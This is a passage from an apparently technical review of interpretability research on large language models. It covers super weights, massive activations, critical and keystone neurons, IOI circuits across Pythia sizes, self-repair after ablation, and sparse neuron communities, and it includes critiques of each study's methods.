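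Because an attention head's weights must add up to 1, the head can place excess attention on a token with a massive activation. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on these tokens, which add a nearly constant amount to the heads' output, much like a bias term. If the massive activation disappears, that attention must shift to other tokens, and every later layer receives input unlike what it received in training.

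Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations to single parameters. If row j and column k of W₃ hold such a "super weight", and neuron k is very active, their product dominates the result:

mⱼ ≈ W₃[j, k] × aₖ

In Llama 2 7B, the super weight is in row 2533, which corresponds to one of the two entries where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. The original Llama 7B has one super weight. Setting it to zero reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent, lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70 to 35 per cent, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

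Super weights persist in larger models, at least up to 30 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues list one for Llama 7B, two for Llama 13B and three for Llama 30B. Llama 2 7B and 13B have one each, while Phi-3 mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, has six.

The massive activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, they recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the published scores after restoration match the original model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity was still above 700 after the restoration.

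### Whether the critical units carry massive activations

In one experiment, Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical units' activations by different factors instead of removing them. The results suggest that the size of these activations is what matters, though they had not set out to find massive activations.

| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
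| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (removed) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of the activations does far less harm than setting them to zero. This would make sense if later layers mainly depend on a very large value for normalisation, because a large negative value can partly replace a large positive one. If the units carried ordinary information, a reversed signal should be at least as harmful as a missing one. Halving the activations is almost harmless, presumably because they are still large enough.

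Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not outliers in activation size, because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors, but a unit the model needs could still have a huge activation. They also report that masking the units changed the normalisation values by exactly zero in every layer. These values can't be the normalised vectors, which must change somewhere if the predictions change.

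They also found that removing the 1,000 units with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly, which is harder to reconcile with massive activations. An average over all tokens could hide an activation that is huge only at the first token, but this is a guess. Phi-3 mini would allow a direct check, because Yu and colleagues published the locations of its super weights and Qin and colleagues found 13 critical units in it.

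### Tests and corrections in 2026

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal of published super weights in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity rose at least 370-fold in all five. They then removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon does not occur in all language models.

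That conclusion goes too far, because the second group chose weights differently. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for sudden jumps in activations, and had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The five models in which the second group found no effect included Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qin and colleagues found 4, 4 and 11 critical units, respectively, in instruction-tuned versions of these three models. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the method for finding super weights than on the claim that models depend on a few parts.

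The same study seems to show a benefit of size, though the comparison may not be even. In OLMo 1B, removing two super weights lowered accuracy on school science questions from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the level expected from guessing. In OLMo 7B, accuracy fell only from 73 to 61 per cent, although perplexity rose just as sharply. Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo 7B and two for OLMo 1B, so the larger model may have kept half of its super weights.

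Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the input to one MLP triggers massive activations, and that this entry is always the same within a model. Once the entry passes a certain value, the MLP's output grows roughly with the square of that entry. A gated MLP multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, so doubling a dominant entry can make the product four times as large. The output also involves only a few columns of the down projection, which would explain why removing very few weights or units can prevent a massive activation.

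Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found critical neurons by recording which ones were highly active while a model answered four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. They selected the neurons that ranked near the top for all four prompts, then removed growing numbers of them. Models with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters scored zero on all four kinds of task without these "keystone neurons". The number of keystone neurons did not change consistently with model size. It rose from 22 to 30 between Llama 1B and 8B, and from 57 to 966 between Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 7B, but fell from 387 to 126 between Qwen3 0.6B and 8B.

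Keystone neurons may not be the same as the critical units that Qin and colleagues found. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B has 1,077 keystone neurons and 10 critical units. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the keystone neurons' activations with an average value broke the model as completely as removing the neurons, so they do not seem to work like constant bias terms. But that average came from the answer tokens, so it might be quite wrong for a neuron mainly active at the first token.

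Models that score zero can still differ in how well they predict text. Removing the keystone neurons raised Qwen3 0.6B's perplexity on web text from 30 to 340, but raised Qwen3 8B's only from 15.7 to 19.5. The larger model still predicted text quite well, even though it no longer gave acceptable answers. It had also lost fewer neurons, so this is not clear evidence that size helped.

A model's design may also matter. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, describes an informal test that removed suspected super weights from several such models. Only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that routing spreads the work over more weights, but did not test this. The search may also have missed the weights that matter in the models that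 kept working.

### Critical without being specialised

A model may need some components for only one kind of input, but it needs its critical units for everything. Without them, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

The typo-specific effect would not reveal this dependence. Suppose removing three critical units reduced both scores of the invented large model from earlier (95 per cent on clean text, 80 with typos) to zero. The effect would be −15 points, even though the model couldn't correct any typos without those units.

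A large model could therefore have no specialised typo neurons and still fail when it loses three units, or have many specialised neurons and be able to do without any one of them. The results of Qin and colleagues show that larger models cannot always cope with the loss of a few parts, but not whether they depend less on neurons specialised for typos, rare words or sentence roles.

Critical neurons could still distort a search for typo neurons, because the score that Tsuji and colleagues used can favour neurons with large activations. But their ablations probably did not remove a complete critical set. Without the typo neurons, the ten models still answered 46 to 91 per cent of the misspelled definitions correctly, which a model that writes only backslashes could not do.

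### The chance of hitting them at random

A random ablation could also include critical neurons, just as the random draws of attention heads may have included essential heads. Tsuji and colleagues removed a random 0.5 per cent of neurons from each model. If losing one particular neuron is enough to make a model fail, a random removal of this kind has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing that failure, whatever the model's size. If losing any one of ten neurons is enough, the chance is about 5 per cent. If the model fails only when four particular neurons are all removed, as with the units in the small Llama models, the chance is less than one in a billion.

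The first case is realistic for some models. The super weight in Llama 7B multiplies the activation of only one neuron, so setting that neuron to zero has the same effect on the massive activation as deleting the weight. A model with several super weights may still work after losing one.

If an experimenter removes a fixed number of neurons at random instead of a fixed share, the chance of removing any particular neuron falls as the model grows. Small models would then look more fragile because they are more likely to lose a critical neuron by chance.

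Removing random neurons can do serious damage without causing a complete collapse. When Tsuji and colleagues did this to Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on misspelled text fell by 8 points. Qin and colleagues found that results varied more between random draws in this model than in any other they tested, so a different draw might have lowered accuracy much more or hardly at all. Random removal can also damage larger models. When Ji and colleagues removed 126 random neurons from Qwen3 8B as a control, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 94 to 64 per cent, while accuracy on multilingual mathematics rose slightly. Repeating the draw would show whether those 126 happened to include neurons needed for harder problems.

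## Circuits across model sizes, and how models compensate for lost parts

The typo neurons and typo heads were sets of components that responded similarly. A circuit is instead the set of all the components that together carry out a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found much the same algorithm in all but the smallest model, although larger models tended to use more components for it. Ablating a component can be a poor guide to what it does, because later components can make up for part of the loss. Researchers have compared this self-repair across six Pythia sizes on only one task, where the larger models repaired less.

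### Completing "John gave a drink to"

The best-known circuit in language models is the one for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Tigges and colleagues describe three steps in the Pythia models:

1. Induction heads, and in most sizes also duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
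2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that appeared earlier and that the model already predicts strongly.

To find the circuit, they treated every attention head and MLP layer as a node, and every route from one node's output to another node as an edge. They also made a corrupted prompt ending in "Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". They used gradients to estimate how much the score would change if each edge carried the signal from the corrupted prompt. They then searched for the smallest set of edges with large estimated effects that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's score while all other edges carried the corrupted signal.

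They did the same for three other tasks. In one, the model has to prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". In another, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The last is subject-verb agreement, such as predicting "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

For IOI, they also tested whether the three steps apply at other model sizes. At each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. Pythia 70M never learned the task.

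This is good evidence that the same types of head matter at each size, but where the result is 50 per cent, other components account for half of the effect. Tigges and colleagues also looked for types of head already described in GPT-2 Small. If a larger model had added a new step, their test would show the known heads accounting for less of the effect, but it would not identify the step.

The individual heads are less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance on the task stayed about the same.

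### More components, but a smaller share

Circuits contained more nodes in larger models. The correlation between model size and node count was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. If each correlation was calculated from the six Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, only the one for the years task would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

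For these correlations, Tigges and colleagues averaged each model's circuit size over all its training checkpoints, although they warn that circuits from early checkpoints, when a model still performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. Their search also started with an upper limit of 5 per cent of a model's edges. If that limit held throughout, it allowed larger circuits in larger models regardless of what the task required.

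Circuits seem to make up a smaller share of larger models. In the token-copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the circuit contained 29 to 32 per cent of all edges in Pythia 70M but 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in Pythia 1.4B. The larger model has about 60 times as many possible edges, so its circuit still has five or six times as many edges as the smaller model's. Rosetta neurons also increased in number while their share fell.

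Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size here, because Pythia 1B has only 128 attention heads and Pythia 410M has 384. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* counted the heads needed for induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. It found 3 in Pythia 1B and 11 in Pythia 410M, or 2 to 3 per cent of the heads in each. The smaller model may have the larger circuit simply because it has more heads, although its count came from a broader search. In OLMo 1B, which has 256 heads, 3 were enough.

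The type of attention could matter more than either count. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen 2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Circuits were much more concentrated in Qwen than in Pythia at comparable sizes. Within Qwen, the circuit for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain size, rather than growing or spreading gradually. Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design.

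Small models can help researchers find circuits in larger ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict which components matter in larger ones, across two model families and six tasks. Some of the predicted circuits preserved the larger model's behaviour better than circuits found by analysing that model directly. The predictions were worse for harder pairs of models.

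### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a head is what its output adds to the right token's logit while every other component keeps its normal output. The total effect is how much that logit changes when an experimenter ablates the head and lets all later components respond. Ablation studies measure the total effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

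self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the paper's example, a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation effect is less than half of the head's contribution.

The head could appear to make no difference if we measured accuracy, because a drop of 0.2 may be too small to change the model's answer.

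In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested, although it would normally be expected to do at least as much because it also deprives later layers of their input.

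In the researchers' examples, when they removed one attention layer, a later one added more to the answer. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. An earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate because dropout disables parts of them during training, but Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

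Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the Pile. Their models included Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama 7B. They found self-repair in all of them, mostly for heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, a model did better without the head. They therefore give no single figure for how much of a head's contribution returns, and report no trend with model size.

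### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before making its prediction, a model divides the final vector by a scaling factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer whose output reaches only the final vector, Rushing and Nanda derive

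change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, then the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 logits lost.

The type of ablation affects this kind of repair. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia 160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head reduced the scaling factor on all of these tokens, while replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduced the factor on 91 per cent of them. The typo experiments set components to zero, which could have made some of their ablation effects smaller.

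Rushing and Nanda write that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of self-repair, but they measured its contribution as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. If later components and normalisation together restored 60 per cent of a direct effect, a value of 30 per cent would mean that normalisation accounted for half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

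Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the model loses only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer repaired at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

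The ablation effect may not be misleading in this case, because the head and the neuron that responds to it together normally raise the logit by 0.3, which is exactly what the ablation removes. The direct effect of 1 overstates the head's importance. However, ablation understates a head's normal contribution when a backup component starts supplying something it did not supply before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components do not switch on in response to damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much each later unit r supported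 the right verdict:

contribution of r = own contribution + γ × λ

A unit with a negative γ supports the verdict more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, most of them neurons, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those γ was negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the units' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well.

A straight line is good evidence against a backup that starts only once the damage reaches some threshold. It does not show that all repair is anti-erasure, because a rise in a unit's contribution from 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same slope as a rise from −0.2 to 0.2. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only units that raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity, so they may have missed other kinds of repair.

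Layers also partly cancel each other's output in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers in five of seven model families tend to add partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If an experimenter weakens one layer's output, the next layer has less to cancel, much as in anti-erasure. But this can't be the only cause of self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, where Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found no such pattern.

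### Less repair in larger Pythia models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the IOI task, the researchers zeroed the heads that contribute most to the right name, excluding copy-suppression heads. The direct contribution lost by removing ten heads varies between models, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads' direct contribution added up to 0.5 logits.

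They separate the repair into three parts:

fall in the score = removed contribution − release − backup − normalisation

Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the right name's lead than before. Backup is the net change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute. The table gives approximate values in logits, some calculated from the published percentages.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
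|---|---|---|
| Normal lead of the right name | 4.4 | 4 |
| Contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair from release | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Repair from backup and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Change in the lead | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while the largest repaired only about a quarter of it. The main reason is that copy-suppression heads normally lower the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in Pythia 410M but by only 0.2 in Pythia 12B, so the larger model can recover little by reducing suppression. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct for it, whereas larger models need less correction. In the four smaller models, the lead did rise above its final value in earlier layers.

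A second comparison, on new prompts and with about 0.8 logits removed, measured how much of the loss left after release was offset by the other attention heads. These heads offset about 80 per cent of it in Pythia 410M and 9 per cent in Pythia 12B. The share fell abruptly, from a large part of the remaining loss in the three smallest models to only about a tenth in those with 2.8 billion parameters or more.

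These results seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help with IOI by lowering the logit of the wrong name. The conflict may come from how each group chose the heads. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal lowered the score, which would exclude any head that mainly suppresses the right name.

The decline in repair may also be specific to tasks that involve copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT models, but on the same task. The damage was also mild, about an eighth of the normal lead, and the models might respond differently to more severe damage.

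If the decline holds more generally, self-repair can't explain why larger models often lost less when experimenters removed their typo neurons or agent neurons. Stronger self-repair in the small models would make them look less dependent on those neurons than they are. For example, suppose an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 0.4 in both a small and a large model. If the small model repaired 60 per cent of the loss and the large one 20 per cent, the ablated neurons had contributed 1 logit in the small model and only 0.5 in the large one.

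### Three reasons for a smaller ablation effect

Suppose removing one component lowers the right answer's logit by 2 in a small model but by only 0.5 in a large one. In the large model, several components may each supply part of the signal. Alternatively, several components may redundantly supply the same signal, with one of them nearly enough on its own. Or later components may compensate for the loss. The table gives a simplified example of each.

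| Reason | How the large model produces 2 logits | Remove one component | Remove it and hold later components at their normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | Four components add 0.5 each | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Redundancy | Two components send a signal to a later one, which adds 2 if it receives both and 1.5 if it receives one | −0.5 | 0 |
| Compensation | One component adds 2, and later ones add 1.5 if it is missing | −0.5 | −2 |

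Removing the whole group lowers the logit by 2 in all three cases, so that test would show that the large model still depends on the group, but not why losing one member did so little harm. Holding the later components at their normal output leaves only the direct effect, which separates the three cases.

This test is much less useful for early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because nearly all of their influence on the output passes through later layers. A neuron in the first few layers that helps turn "youneg" into "young" would therefore have a direct effect near zero whether or not it was redundant. To test for redundancy there, one could remove the early neurons one at a time and then together, and measure how well the model still recovers the word a few layers later.

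More than one of these reasons could usually explain the accuracy figures from earlier ablations, including Garg and Beck's figures for their small number-sequence model.

### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single node, so their work doesn't show how many of a layer's neurons a task needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, including sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" rather than "has". They chose neurons by each neuron's estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, using 300 pairs of sentences for each type, and tested them on 40 others.

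A good circuit must pass two tests that use mean ablation. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that remains when experimenters ablate everything outside the circuit, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when they ablate the circuit itself, and should be close to 0. The second test can reveal redundancy, because a circuit would pass the first test but fail the second if the model could produce the right verb by another route.

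About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to the ideal on both tests. Those 200 are about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from the entries of the MLPs' outputs, instead of from neurons, needed about 100 times as many components.

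Subject-verb agreement is an unusually narrow task, with two candidate answers and sentences built from templates. The result shows that a model with 8 billion parameters can rely on very few neurons for one grammatical choice, but it does not show that the model does so for varied text. Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but to further support their method, not to compare model sizes.

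### Groups of neurons found without choosing a task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task in advance. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the predicted next token. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, then divided the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

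They then zeroed neurons on new prompts and measured how far the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new probabilities. To pass, a community had to be both necessary and sufficient within a set of layers:

- Necessity: removing the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that rank among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of prompts, changes it by at most 0.2.
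- Layer necessity: removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the community, changes it by at least 0.7.

Without the third condition, a community could seem sufficient only because the model did not need those layers.

One community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons changed the predictions by a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When Shilov and colleagues kept these six and four of the frequently influential neurons and removed the other 86,006 neurons in the six layers, the median change was only 0.053.

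The six neurons are also clearly redundant. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several could change the prediction substantially.

As in the typo experiments, the random neurons are a weak control because they probably have smaller activations. The sufficiency test is more convincing, because a generally disruptive set of neurons would not preserve the prediction when almost all the others are removed.

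Such small groups explain only some of the model's predictions. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. The communities only partly explain even these predictions, because attention and the MLPs in all other layers stay active during the tests. Shilov and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers for each community, which raised the chance that one would pass.

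Some communities deal with word forms, such as one that detects the plural ending "-s" and another that detects the adverb ending "-ly". Shilov and colleagues describe none for misspelled words, but their prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, where typos are probably rare. Researchers could look for one using misspelled text, with the same words split in unusual ways as a control.

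Shilov and colleagues studied only one model, so their results do not show whether communities grow, shrink or become more redundant in larger models. Running the same search in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B would allow a comparison. For a behaviour that all three models share, such as choosing a word after "an", one could count how many neurons each model needs to preserve its prediction and how many it can lose before the prediction changes.
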